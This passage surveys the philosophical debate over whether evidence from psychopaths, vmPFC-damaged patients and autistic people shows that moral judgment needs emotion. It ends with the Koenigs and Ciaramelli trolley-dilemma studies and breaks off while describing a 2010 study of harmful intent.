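The philosopher Shaun Nichols used Blair's results in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) to argue that reason alone cannot produce moral judgment, and he developed the argument in his book *Sentimental Rules* (2004). In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), the philosopher Adina Roskies used evidence from patients such as EVR to argue against a different view, motivational internalism. She argued that these patients sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things but have no motivation to do them.

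### From psychopaths to sentimentalism

Nichols's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Psychopaths reason about as well as other people.
2. Psychopaths lack some normal emotions, especially in response to other people's suffering.
3. Psychopaths do not properly grasp that hurting people is morally wrong and not just against the rules.
4. If reason alone produced moral judgment, anyone who reasoned normally would grasp this.

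Premises 1, 3 and 4 together imply that reason alone does not produce moral judgment. Premise 2 suggests that emotion is also needed, but this step is less secure because psychopaths might also lack something else that matters for moral judgment.

The philosopher Massimo Reichlin notes that Nichols was attacking two kinds of rationalism. Nichols used the four premises against empirical rationalism, the view that people in fact reach moral judgments by using their rational capacities. Conceptual rationalism is the view that, because of what "wrong" means, calling an act wrong implies that everyone has a reason not to do it, so a rational person who understood the word would have some motivation to refrain.

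Nichols used a survey to argue against conceptual rationalism. He described to students a psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care, and most of them said that this man really does understand that it is wrong. If the meaning of "wrong" ruled out such a person, competent English speakers should have noticed. But the students' answer is in tension with premise 3, which says that real psychopaths don't properly understand. Nichols can reply that the survey shows only what people mean by "wrong", and that people may be mistaken about psychopaths.

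The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, makes a stronger claim, that emotional dispositions are part of moral judgment itself. Suppose Maria thinks stealing is wrong. According to Prinz, she must be disposed to feel guilt or shame if she steals, and anger or a similar emotion if someone else does. One without the other isn't enough. You might feel disgust when a friend accidentally cuts her finger open, but you wouldn't feel guilty about cutting your own, so you don't think that cutting a finger by accident is immoral. The argument about psychopaths is then short:

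1. Nobody judges an act wrong without being disposed to feel guilt or shame for doing it and anger or a similar emotion at others who do it.
2. Psychopaths lack these dispositions.
3. So psychopaths do not judge acts wrong, whatever they say.

The conclusion follows, but premise 1 is the constitutive claim, so the argument can't be evidence for that claim. Prinz therefore also argues from the evidence on psychopaths to premise 1. He points out that they have severe emotional deficits and, according to Blair, treat moral rules as conventional, as we should expect if premise 1 is true. However, the developmental claim predicts this too, and the prisoners in Blair's first study actually treated conventional rules as moral.

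Prinz has two other arguments for premise 1. One relies on an experiment in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a neutral word such as "often". These people then judged characters in a story more harshly if the story contained the word. But this result supports at most the causal claim.

The other argument appeals to when we would say that someone has made a moral judgment. Someone can be convinced that an act would maximise happiness and still doubt that it is morally good. But if a woman is furious with a man for what he did, and would feel guilty if she had done it herself, Prinz thinks she already believes it was wrong. Even if he is right, this shows only that blaming emotions are sufficient for a moral judgment, while the argument about psychopaths requires them to be necessary. Eggers reviewed the evidence in 2022 and found no compelling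 support for either claim.

### Do psychopaths really reason well?

Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, disputes Nichols's first premise and argues that psychopaths' practical reason, meaning their reasoning about what to do, is impaired. The premise is easy to believe because psychopaths can talk well and score normally on intelligence tests. If Maibom is right, a rationalist can explain psychopaths' moral failings as well as a sentimentalist can.

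Karl, an invented example, is on parole and wants above all to stay out of prison. One night he misses the last bus and steals a car to get home, though he could have walked and knows what will happen if the police stop him. Karl might do well on logic puzzles, but he doesn't take the obvious means to his own most important end. If his own future has so little influence on what he does, it isn't surprising that other people's welfare has little influence either.

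Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, also concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism. In her view, psychopaths are indifferent to morality because they can't properly consider and act on the reasons available to them. She supports this partly by comparing psychopaths with autistic people.

One problem with this account is that the PCL-R gives points for impulsivity, irresponsibility and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so high scorers will include many people like Karl. It would be more informative to test people who are callous but careful. Jurjako and colleagues mention research suggesting that some psychopaths stay out of prison because they have better than average reasoning and self-control. If these psychopaths grasp moral wrongs as poorly as Karl does, poor practical reasoning is probably not the cause.

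Second, poor practical reasoning is a better explanation of psychopaths' wrongdoing than of their answers in Blair's test. Nobody needs foresight or self-control to say whether it would still be wrong for children to hit each other if the teacher allowed it. A rationalist could say that Karl never learned the difference between moral and conventional rules because he reasoned badly as a child, but this is another developmental claim that needs its own evidence.

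A sentimentalist can also accept that Karl reasons badly and blame his emotions for it. Finlay (2011), in *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, suggests that caring about other people and about one's own future both depend on vividly imagining how somebody would feel in a situation that isn't present. Psychopaths also seem to feel less fear than most people. Karl may steal the car because the thought of prison doesn't frighten him, much as Damasio's patients kept choosing from the $100 decks.

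Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, uses Damasio's work to defend rationalism. If emotions are part of how people respond to reasons, then a lack of emotion is a defect of reason, and moral rules can still be rules of reason. Coates thinks this is a better defence than attributing psychopaths' behaviour mainly to bad reasoning. But the defence requires giving up the claim that moral judgment does not need emotion, which is the part of rationalism that Nichols and Prinz most wanted to refute.

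Nichols's second premise is also unclear about whether psychopaths lack cognitive empathy as well as affective empathy. Suppose Karl knows exactly how frightened his victim is but doesn't feel frightened himself. He should still be able to work out that other people condemn the attack because of the victim's fear. If he can't explain why it was wrong, he probably doesn't understand the fear. Finlay thinks most psychopaths lack this understanding, and notes that they do poorly on some tests of recognising emotions.

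This helps the rationalist, because not knowing what a victim feels is a gap in knowledge, and on any theory such gaps should damage moral judgment. The sentimentalist can answer that Karl doesn't understand fear because he has hardly ever felt it. If so, he would need emotion to learn what other people feel, but it wouldn't follow that emotion is part of judging.

### Roskies's argument against internalism

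Internalists accept that other motives may outweigh the motivation that comes with a moral judgment. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation*, a person may end up lying about a prior commitment but still have some motivation not to lie. Roskies argued as follows:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it.
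2. Patients with vmPFC damage sincerely judge that they ought to do certain things.
3. These patients have no motivation to do those things.
4. So internalism is false.

One real patient would be enough to refute internalism, because internalists say the connection between judgment and motivation is necessary. Roskies could cite patients' normal answers on Kohlberg's measure for premise 2, and their conduct and weak skin responses to emotional pictures for premise 3.

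She expected internalists to reply by weakening their view, and presented them with a dilemma. If they say only that moral judgments usually motivate people, their view is uninteresting because nobody will disagree with it. If they say that moral judgments always do, the patients are counterexamples.

### Replies to Roskies

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine published the best-known reply in 2008. According to Miller's review of *Moral Psychology, Volume 3*, where it appeared, they doubted that many internalists held the view in premise 1. They proposed that, other things being equal, a person has some motivation to do something if she judges that she ought to do it in a situation she believes she is actually in. EVR has no dying wife and no drug to steal when an interviewer asks him whether Heinz should steal the drug, so even an internalist shouldn't expect him to have any motivation.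 A better test would be whether he has any motivation to repay a friend when he thinks "I ought to pay him back today".

Roskies replied that this version was too weak. Michael Smith's version is harder to dismiss. Smith holds that someone who judges that she ought to do something either has some motivation to do it or is practically irrational. This isn't trivial, since it rules out a perfectly rational person who knows what is right and doesn't care. But EVR's case can't refute it, because he made disastrous decisions about money and marriage, so an internalist can call him irrational.

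Kennett and Fine also attacked premise 2. They said that Roskies relied mainly on the patient EVR, that EVR had reasoned only about what other people should do, and that researchers had rarely studied moral reasoning in vmPFC patients. Roskies replied by citing more studies of such patients.

Michael Cholbi made a different objection to premise 2. He accepted that vmPFC patients understand moral concepts and reason well with them, but doubted that they believe what they say. You can reason that if enslaving people is wrong then so is selling them, whatever you think of slavery. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that such reasoning can't tell you whether selling people is wrong unless you also have a view about slavery. Since the patients answer such questions as other people do, they presumably hold the same views.

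Cholbi also argued that these patients have trouble telling what others believe and are therefore unreliable about their own beliefs. Roskies pointed out that the patients in the research he cited had passed ordinary tests of understanding that someone can hold a false belief. They failed only a test about social blunders, which required working out how a remark would make somebody feel.

EVR's history also supports Roskies, because it would be strange if surgery in adulthood had removed his belief that cheating is wrong but left him able to say that cheating is wrong and reason about it. Roskies proposed that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compared vmPFC damage with hippocampal damage, which stops people from forming new memories but leaves old ones intact. On her model, the injury cuts the route by which a moral belief normally activates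 emotion and motivation. This version of the developmental claim fits the finding that injuries in infancy harm moral reasoning more than injuries in adulthood.

Premise 3, that the patients have no motivation, is weaker, because the evidence shows at most that they have less than other people. EVR's failure to act on a judgment doesn't show that he had no motivation to, since people often fail to do what they want to do. EVR presumably wanted his business to succeed, and he still went bankrupt. Kennett and Fine therefore thought that a general impairment in decision-making explained his conduct better than a loss of moral motivation. Roskies replied that the loss of moral motivation could be part of the general impairment. That is possible, but then she needs evidence of the loss apart from his bad decisions.

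The skin responses don't supply that evidence, because they show how the patients reacted to pictures, not to their own moral judgments. People can also be motivated without sweating, as when they calmly pay an electricity bill. Kennett and Fine concluded that clinicians had not found "a single clear-cut example of the amoralist", meaning a person who makes sincere moral judgments and doesn't care about them at all.

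An internalist could also accept that the patients have less motivation but say that their judgments are weaker too. Someone who is only half convinced that he ought to ring his mother will feel only a slight pull to do so. This would preserve the link between judgment and motivation, but internalists would need evidence that the patients' judgments are weaker, other than their reduced motivation.

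### Who counts as judging?

Nichols and Prinz deny that psychopaths properly make moral judgments, while Roskies argues that vmPFC patients do. Yet the two groups seem quite similar. Both can have normal intelligence and weak emotional responses, and both can say what is right and then behave badly.

Each argument depends on whether its subjects make sincere moral judgments. If psychopaths sincerely judge that hurting people is wrong but don't care, they are no evidence that moral judgment needs emotion, and Roskies could use them against internalism. If EVR only repeats what others say, he is no evidence against internalism. Roskies's description of vmPFC patients also conflicts with Prinz's theory, which says that no one can make a sincere moral judgment without a disposition to feel guilt or anger.

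Nichols and Roskies could both be right, since EVR had decades of normal emotional life and psychopaths didn't. Roskies says that vmPFC patients, unlike psychopaths, seem able to tell moral from conventional wrongs. But the study she cites, by Saver and Damasio, examined only EVR.

Many philosophers have suspected that psychopaths use moral words only to report what other people think is right or wrong. R. M. Hare, who is not the author of the psychopathy checklist, called this the "inverted commas" use. For example, a tourist who says it is wrong to wear shoes in a certain temple may mean only that the local people think so. Finlay similarly calls psychopaths' moral verdicts deferential. He argues that they can't be giving their own views, because they obviously give no weight to rules or to other people's welfare when they decide what to do.

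This argument assumes part of what is in dispute. Suppose Dora says she ought to visit her sick father, but never goes and never seems to feel any pull to go. An internalist may conclude that she doesn't really think she ought to. If he counts a judgment as sincere only when it motivates, no patient could refute him, because an unmotivated patient's judgment would not count as sincere. Internalism would then be true by definition, and evidence from brain damage would be irrelevant to it.

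Cholbi replied that people don't believe something unless they behave as believers characteristically do. Roskies objected that if "characteristically" means "always", he has assumed internalism. If it means "usually", there can be exceptions, and vmPFC patients may be among them.

The definition of sincere judgment can also be too broad. If giving the normal answers is enough, then even a psychopath who has only memorised them judges sincerely, and is a counterexample to both Prinz and the internalists.

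To settle the matter, researchers would need evidence of sincerity that doesn't depend on whether the person feels anything or acts on the judgment. They could ask people whether an act is wrong and, separately, whether most other people think it is. Someone who only repeats common opinion should give the same answer to both questions. If EVR said that cheating on taxes is wrong even though most people see nothing wrong with it, it would be hard to argue that he was only repeating what others think.

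## Autistic people as a counterexample to Humean sentimentalism, from 2002

Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that a lack of empathy doesn't explain why psychopaths are amoral, because autistic people also have trouble with empathy and yet many of them care a lot about doing the right thing.

She argued against Hume's view that moral concern comes from sympathy, by which he meant sharing other people's feelings. Suppose Hume sees a stranger crying. He forms an idea of her grief, which becomes so vivid that he feels some grief himself. Because he also shares the pain of victims of cruelty, he disapproves of cruelty even when it doesn't affect him. If Hume is right, someone who could never share other people's feelings would have no moral concern.

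### Kennett's argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If moral concern depends on empathy, people who lack empathy have no moral concern.
2. Autistic people lack empathy.
3. Many autistic people have moral concern.
4. So moral concern does not depend on empathy.

Kennett then needed another explanation of why psychopaths are amoral. According to Bollard's *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (2013), Kennett's explanation is that autistic people have a "reverence for reason" which psychopaths lack. The idea comes from Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to act on.

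Nadia, an invented example, is autistic and seldom notices when her colleagues are annoyed. One of them tells her that he can't work while her radio is on. Nadia doesn't share his irritation, but she would want him to turn off a radio that kept her from working, and she can't think of a reason she should be an exception. So she turns hers off.

This argument is about moral agency, which includes acting on moral judgments as well as making them. But to turn off the radio because she ought to, Nadia must first judge that she ought to. If she really makes that judgment without emotion, she is a bigger problem for sentimentalists than EVR was. EVR had 35 years of normal feelings to learn from, while autism begins in early childhood, so Nadia would also be a counterexample to the developmental claim.

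### Real victims and cry babies

Kennett could cite a 1996 study in which Blair gave autistic children the moral/conventional task. He divided them by whether they could pass false belief tests, which measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. In the best-known test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children who understand that Sally has a false belief say she will look in the basket. *Transgressors, victims, and cry babies* (Leslie, Mallon and DiCorcia, 2006) reports that both the children who passed and those who failed distinguished moral from conventional wrongs.

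This is evidence that children can make the distinction without being good at taking other people's perspectives. Blair did not conclude that they can make it without emotion, because his violence inhibition mechanism requires only a reaction to signs of distress, and he thought that autistic children have this reaction. In 1999 he reported that their bodies respond to other people's distress.

Leslie and colleagues saw a problem with both Blair's study and the earlier research on other children. A child who says that pulling hair is bad even if the teacher allows it might just be reacting to the victim's tears. They called this the "knee jerk" hypothesis. If it is correct, the task doesn't measure moral judgment.

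They first checked whether autistic children make simple moral judgments. They told stories to 19 autistic children, aged seven to 16, and 45 other children, aged three to five. In one story Patty hits Sarah for taking a stuffed bear, and in another Patty shares her candy with Sarah. Only one of the autistic children passed both false belief tests, but as a group they judged the stories much as four- and five-year-olds did. They thought hitting was bad and deserved punishment, and sharing was good and deserved a reward. Their scores on the false belief tests were almost unrelated to their moral judgments.

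In the second experiment, 17 of the autistic children and 15 four- and five-year-olds heard a story about a "cry baby". James and Tammy each have a cookie, and the teacher has said that anybody can eat their own. James wants Tammy's cookie too, so he bursts into tears when she eats hers. If children condemned whatever makes somebody cry, they would condemn Tammy. Neither group did, though both condemned a girl who made another girl cry by pulling her hair.

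On average, the children still condemned pulling hair when the teacher allowed it, so they weren't simply obeying her. The knee-jerk hypothesis therefore looks wrong for both groups. But a Humean can accept this result, since Hume never thought that we should sympathize with everyone who cries. Perhaps the children felt less sorry for James because he was being unreasonable. Seeing him as unreasonable requires some thought about who is entitled to the cookie, and a rationalist will say that this thought is the moral judgment.

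The experiment was less conclusive about the moral/conventional distinction. After the teacher gave permission, both groups still thought pulling hair was wrong but were neutral about wearing pyjamas to school. However, her permission softened their verdicts on both acts by about the same amount, when it should have affected the verdict on pyjamas more. Leslie and colleagues suspected they had used too few stories, and only seven of the autistic children were available for the second set.

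### How autistic adults explain their verdicts

In *Moral judgment in adults with autism spectrum disorders*, Zalla, Barlassina and colleagues (2011) asked 20 autistic adults in France and 33 other adults of similar age and intelligence for reasons as well as verdicts. Their stories included moral wrongs, conventional wrongs and disgusting acts, such as a dinner guest spitting in his water and then drinking it. Shaun Nichols had found that people treat such disgusting acts as less dependent on authority than ordinary breaches of convention. He took this to show that strong feelings make a rule seem more than conventional.

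| | Autistic adults | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Seriousness of moral wrongs (out of 14) | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Seriousness of disgusting acts | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Seriousness of conventional wrongs | 8.5 | 5.6 |
| Moral wrongs still wrong if permitted (out of 2) | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Disgusting acts still wrong if permitted | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Conventional wrongs still wrong if permitted | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reasons for moral verdicts that mention someone's welfare | 37% | 77% |
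| Reasons for moral verdicts that mention rules | 43% | 11% |

The autistic adults passed the most important part of the test. They thought hitting would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it, and they mostly thought wearing pyjamas to school would not be. But they took breaches of convention and disgusting acts more seriously than the other adults did, and they tended to explain moral wrongs by citing a rule.

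Zalla and colleagues concluded that autistic people's emotional reactions let them tell rules backed by feeling from mere conventions, but that telling a moral wrong from a disgusting act requires cognitive empathy. The scores for permission complicate this, because the autistic adults thought permission excused disgusting acts more than moral wrongs. The difference between the two was unreliable only in their ratings of seriousness.

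The reasons people gave are also hard to interpret. Someone who says "you're not allowed to hit people" may know that hitting hurts but think it too obvious to mention. Grant and three colleagues (2005) found that autistic children judged blame by motive as often as other children did, and thought it worse to injure a person than to damage property, but mostly justified their judgments by repeating the story. The same problem weakens an argument about Blair's prisoners, who also rarely mentioned the victim. The autistic adults show that people can leave the victim out of their reasons and still treat moral wrongs as independent of authority.

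### Accidents and failed attempts

The stories about hitting and pulling hair are easy in one respect, because the culprit means to do harm and does it. Moran, Young and colleagues (2011) separated intention from outcome in *Impaired theory of mind for moral judgment in high-functioning autism*. Suppose Grace is visiting a chemical factory and puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In one version she thinks the powder is sugar, but it is poison and the friend dies. In another she thinks it is poison, but it is sugar and the friend is fine. Most people judge Grace more harshly in the second version.

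Moran and colleagues gave 24 stories of this general kind to 13 autistic adults and 15 other adults, who rated each act from 1 (completely forbidden) to 7 (completely permissible). The autistic adults had an average IQ of 120 and did as well as non-autistic adults on a false belief test. The two groups gave similar ratings to deliberate harms, failed attempts and harmless acts. But the autistic adults judged accidents more harshly and did not reliably rate them as more permissible than failed attempts.

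Moran and colleagues think the autistic adults understood what Grace believed but gave it too little weight against the death. Typical children go through a similar stage at four or five, when they can say where Sally will look for her marble but still blame people heavily for accidents.

Autistic people condemned the failed attempts about as strongly as everybody else, which they would not have done if they ignored intentions. *Narrative discourse comprehension in Greek-speaking children with autism spectrum disorder* also reviews a study in which autistic children noticed a character's bad intention even though they did worse than other children on a harder false belief test.

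A harsh judgment of an accident needn't be a mistake, either. Moran and colleagues say that their task has no truly correct answers, and that it may be unreasonable to assume that white powder in a chemical factory is sugar. An autistic adult who blames Grace may think that she was careless. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants whether she should have checked the powder, and compare these accidents with ones that nobody could have foreseen.

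On the same stories, patients with vmPFC damage showed the opposite pattern and were unusually lenient about failed attempts. Moran and colleagues call this a double dissociation and suggest that the patients knew what Grace intended but did not react to it emotionally. If so, giving intentions their usual weight requires both understanding them and reacting to them, and autistic people have difficulty mainly with the understanding. This account is very different from Kennett's, in which autistic people manage without emotion.

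### Not noticing and not caring

Bollard disputes Kennett's second premise, that autistic people lack empathy. Kennett defined empathy as imagining yourself in another person's position and coming to feel their emotion as a result. On that definition, anyone who has trouble imagining another person's position will also seem to lack the emotion. But someone who fails to notice that a colleague is upset might still feel sorry for him once he tells them.

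In an experiment by Marian Sigman and colleagues, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely than other children to notice. According to Bollard, those who noticed responded emotionally and comforted the parent as often as the other children did. Leslie and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that autistic children show little affective empathy. Both descriptions can be true of the group as a whole, but if Bollard is right, autistic children responded less mostly because fewer of them noticed.

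Isabel Dziobek and colleagues found something similar in adults. They showed people photographs and asked what the person in each one was thinking or feeling. The autistic adults did worse than the others, but once they were told the right answer, they reported as much feeling for the person as the others did. It is easier to exaggerate compassion in a questionnaire than to fake the bodily responses that Blair measured in autistic children.

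Bollard also retells the story of Jerry, an autistic 14-year-old who vanished during a family day out in a Mexican border town. After a frantic search, his family found that he had walked ten miles back to their hotel. It hadn't occurred to him that they would worry. Jim Sinclair, who is autistic, describes this sort of failure as "not understanding rather than not caring".

"Lacks empathy" therefore has two meanings in Kennett's argument. If it means that autistic people are poor at working out what others feel, premise 2 is plausible, but the argument shows only that moral concern doesn't require much skill at working this out. If it means that they don't respond to others' feelings with feelings of their own, the argument would count against Hume, but premise 2 is probably false.

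Bollard goes further and argues that autistic people's affective empathy is crucial to their reverence for reason. Nadia can see that she and her colleague are in the same position, but perhaps this moves her only because she cares whether he is miserable. Bollard may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Nadia has both the feeling and the reasoning, so we can't tell from her good conduct which of them she needs. To settle that, Kennett would need someone who is conscientious but never responds to other people's distress, even when it is pointed out.

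### McGeer and the concern for order

The philosopher Victoria McGeer (2008) gave sentimentalists another reply in *Varieties of moral agency*. She accepts that many autistic people are devoted to rules, but thinks this devotion is itself emotional. On her account, they strongly want the world to be orderly and make sense, and they get upset when people break rules for no reason. If Nadia turns off her radio because she can't bear inconsistency, she is acting at least partly from emotion, though not from sympathy.

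McGeer's account would save sentimentalism in general, but not Hume's version. It also explains why the autistic adults in France judged breaches of convention so severely and cited rules so often. But a desire for order can't be the whole explanation. Wearing pyjamas to class is at least as disorderly as pulling hair, yet when someone in charge allowed both, autistic children and adults still condemned pulling hair more. They must also have been responding to something else, presumably that pulling hair hurts. A rationalist could add that people who already believe in a rule often get upset when others break it, so the distress may come from the judgment.

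Later research suggests that people can care about rules without respecting authority. Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024) found that autistic participants endorsed "binding" moral values, such as loyalty to one's group and obedience to authority, less than other people did, and reported weaker social comparison emotions, such as envy. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that autistic people rely less on others' approval when making moral judgments, and that applying rules consistently can protect them from a group that bends its principles. For example, someone who insists on following the expenses policy when the whole office is cheating may seem rigid, but is right to insist on it.

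### The double empathy problem

Some philosophers have drawn much harsher conclusions from the belief that autistic people lack empathy. According to Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), Deborah Barnbaum holds that autistic people have no moral capacity at all, while Nathan Stout claims, more mildly, that they struggle with the finer details of moral judgment. The essay's author, who is autistic, rejects the belief about empathy behind such arguments, and uses the title to ask about non-autistic people what philosophers usually ask about autistic people.

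The autistic sociologist Damian Milton gave the best-known version of this objection in 2012, which he called the double empathy problem. He argued that when an autistic and a non-autistic person misunderstand each other, the failure is mutual, because each has trouble imagining a way of experiencing the world so unlike their own. Jerry's family failed to foresee that he would walk back to the hotel, just as he failed to foresee their panic, but only his mistake was treated as evidence of a disorder.

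Milton's argument casts doubt on tests in which people interpret faces or awkward remarks. If the people in the photographs aren't autistic, an autistic person's low score may show only that he finds non-autistic people hard to read. The argument applies less to the stories Moran and colleagues used, which state what each character believed. But Moran and colleagues still treated the non-autistic pattern as normal and the autistic one as an impairment, though by their own account neither was incorrect. *Morality in autism spectrum disorder* (Dempsey, Moore and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 29 studies of autistic people's moral decisions, found widely varying results, and suggested that researchers try a framework that doesn't assume a deficit.

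If Milton is right, autistic people should understand one another better than they understand non-autistic people. Kennett's second premise would then be doubtful even as a claim about perspective-taking, because it would describe only autistic people's understanding of non-autistic people.

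## Brain damage and sacrificial dilemmas, 2001 to 2025

Researchers score Kohlberg's interview on the reasons people give, and Blair's task uses acts that nearly everyone condemns, so neither is good at detecting a small change in someone's verdicts. Sacrificial dilemmas are more sensitive because healthy people disagree about them. Since 2007 researchers have relied on them heavily to test moral judgment in adults with brain damage.

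### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, you can save the five only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both actions kill one person and save five, but most people say they would flip the switch, while far fewer say they would push the stranger.

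The psychologist Joshua Greene explained the difference with a dual-process theory, based on brain scans he and his colleagues published in 2001 and 2004. According to the theory, a fast emotional aversion to hurting someone competes with slower reasoning about harms and benefits. The thought of flipping a switch is hardly upsetting, so people tend to count the lives and say yes, but the thought of shoving a man to his death horrifies them, and they say no unless they reason their way past the horror. Greene called dilemmas like the footbridge "personal" and those like the switch "impersonal".

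*Cold or calculating?* explains that, in the scans, people who gave the utilitarian answer to difficult dilemmas showed more activity in regions associated with deliberation. An answer counts as utilitarian if it approves the sacrifice, whatever the person's motive. Some utilitarians like the scan finding because it suggests that they think harder than other people, not that they care less. But Omar might approve of pushing the stranger because he reasoned past his horror or because he never felt any.

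A scan also can't show whether an emotion produced a verdict or followed from it. If Huebner and colleagues are right that emotion often follows judgment, people who have lost the emotion should answer both kinds of dilemma normally. If Greene is right, they should answer impersonal dilemmas normally but approve personal sacrifices more often than other people do.

### Six patients in Iowa

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested these predictions on six people who had suffered damage to both sides of the vmPFC as adults. They compared these six with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the regions thought to matter for emotion.

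The researchers had two kinds of evidence that the six patients had lost normal social emotion. All six had weak skin conductance responses to emotionally charged pictures, such as mutilated bodies, while the ten comparison patients who took the same test responded normally. A neuropsychologist who didn't know the study's hypotheses used interviews and reports from relatives to rate each vmPFC patient's capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt from 0 (normal) to 3 (severely impaired). Five patients got a 3 for all three emotions. The sixth got a 2 for empathy and embarrassment and a 1 for guilt. The patients clearly had emotional problems in daily life, but nobody measured what they felt while considering the dilemmas.

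Everyone answered yes-or-no "Would you?" questions about 50 short scenarios. Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, 11 were impersonal and 21 were personal. Ten other people had rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the personal ones an average of 5.9 and the impersonal ones 3.0.

Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by how much the comparison groups agreed about them. Nearly everybody in those groups gave the same answer in the eight low-conflict scenarios, such as abandoning your baby because you don't want to look after it. They disagreed about the other 13, the high-conflict scenarios, such as smothering your baby to save several other people.

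The vmPFC patients answered normally when the scenario was non-moral, impersonal or low-conflict. In the high-conflict scenarios they were more likely to approve the act, with an odds ratio of 4.70 compared with healthy people and 5.38 compared with the other patients. If a healthy person had a one-in-three chance of approving, an odds ratio of 4.70 would give a vmPFC patient about a 70% chance. With only six vmPFC patients, the comparison with healthy people barely reached statistical significance, but the vmPFC patients approved more often than both comparison groups in all 13 high-conflict scenarios.

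This is what Greene's theory predicts, and it is hard to explain if emotion only follows judgment. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, such as "don't harm people" and "do what is best overall". Abandoning the baby breaks both rules, so the patients gave the normal answer. But the rules conflict over smothering the baby, and knowing both isn't enough to choose between them. The researchers suggest that a healthy person's feelings help to settle the conflict, but they don't really explain why patients without those feelings so often favoured the rule about overall benefit.

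### Did the scenarios test what they were supposed to?

The philosophers Kahane and Shackel objected in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?* (2008) that many of the scenarios had nothing to do with utilitarianism. In one impersonal scenario, you find a rich stranger's wallet and can keep the cash. Keeping it means putting yourself first, which utilitarians don't recommend.

Kahane and Shackel asked five professional moral philosophers to classify the scenarios. By this classification, only 45% of the impersonal scenarios and 48% of the personal ones offered a choice between utilitarian and non-utilitarian options. Eight of the 13 high-conflict scenarios clearly offered that choice, but so did two of the low-conflict ones. The scenarios had been sorted into high and low conflict by how people answered them rather than by their content.

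In their reply, Koenigs and colleagues analysed their data again using the philosophers' classification:

| What the scenario opposed | vmPFC patients who said yes | Healthy people | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall result against duty (15 scenarios) | 71% | 51% | 49% |
| Self-interest against duty (9 scenarios) | 6% | 2% | 10% |

The results in the first row answer the objection, since the patients gave more utilitarian answers even when philosophers had decided which answers counted as utilitarian. If the patients had stopped caring about other people, they should have said yes to selfish harms too, but the second row shows that they hardly ever did. People who suffered similar damage in childhood said yes to such harms more often.

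The new analysis doesn't answer another objection from Kahane and Shackel. People had rated the low-conflict acts as just as emotional as the high-conflict ones, so if the patients lacked the normal emotional reaction to both, their answers should have changed for both. They changed only for the high-conflict acts. Koenigs and colleagues replied that abandoning a baby for convenience, a low-conflict act, is horrible but not morally ambiguous, so a learned rule is enough to condemn it. That seems reasonable, but it also means that the patients could reach a large share of ordinary moral verdicts without the usual feelings, which limits how much the study supports sentimentalism.

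### Follow-up studies

Researchers in Italy soon found the same thing in different patients. *Selective deficit in personal moral judgment following damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Ciaramelli, Muccioli and colleagues, 2007) compared seven vmPFC patients with 12 healthy people. The patients judged personal violations acceptable more often and more quickly than the healthy people did, as you would expect if they had no aversion to overcome. They answered normally on impersonal and non-moral dilemmas. Since this study asked what was acceptable, the result in Iowa can't be due only to patients being frank about what they would do.

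*A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues, 2010) was the first study to measure emotion during the task, by recording skin conductance while people considered the dilemmas. The vmPFC patients approved 59% of the personal violations, compared with 32% for healthy people. Healthy people's skin conductance rose more before they approved a personal violation than before they rejected one, and those with the largest difference tended to approve the fewest violations. The patients showed no such difference.

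This is the most direct evidence that a missing emotional response explains the patients' judgments. But people also sweat when they concentrate, and the healthy participants took longer to approve a personal violation (about five seconds) than to reject one (less than four). Some of their skin response may therefore reflect the effort of a hard decision rather than dread of hurting someone, although that dread may be what made the decision hard.

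In *Harming kin to save strangers* (2011), Thomas, Croft and Tranel asked about indirect harms as well, including harm to a relative that would save strangers. The vmPFC patients again approved more sacrifices than other people, whether the harm was direct or indirect and whether the question was about themselves or somebody else. Greene's distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas may therefore not be the important one, since most people would feel awful about an impersonal act such as flipping a switch if their brother were on the side track.

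*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies in which people with frontal head injuries or a form of dementia that damages the frontal lobes also approved more high-conflict sacrifices. One of the largest, *Atypical moral judgment following traumatic brain injury* (Martins, Faísca and colleagues, 2012), included 29 patients and 41 healthy people. The damage in these conditions usually extends well beyond the vmPFC, so they are less useful for identifying which region matters. But *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that the state of the vmPFC predicted patients' utilitarian answers, even though their worst damage was in the temporal lobes.

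### Attempted murder

The dilemmas describe situations few people have ever had to think about, such as pushing a stranger off a bridge. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) used more ordinary stories, including the one about Grace and the white powder. Nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with other injuries and eight healthy people rated how permissible each act was. Five of the vmPFC patients had also been in the 2007 study, so the sample wasn't entirely new.

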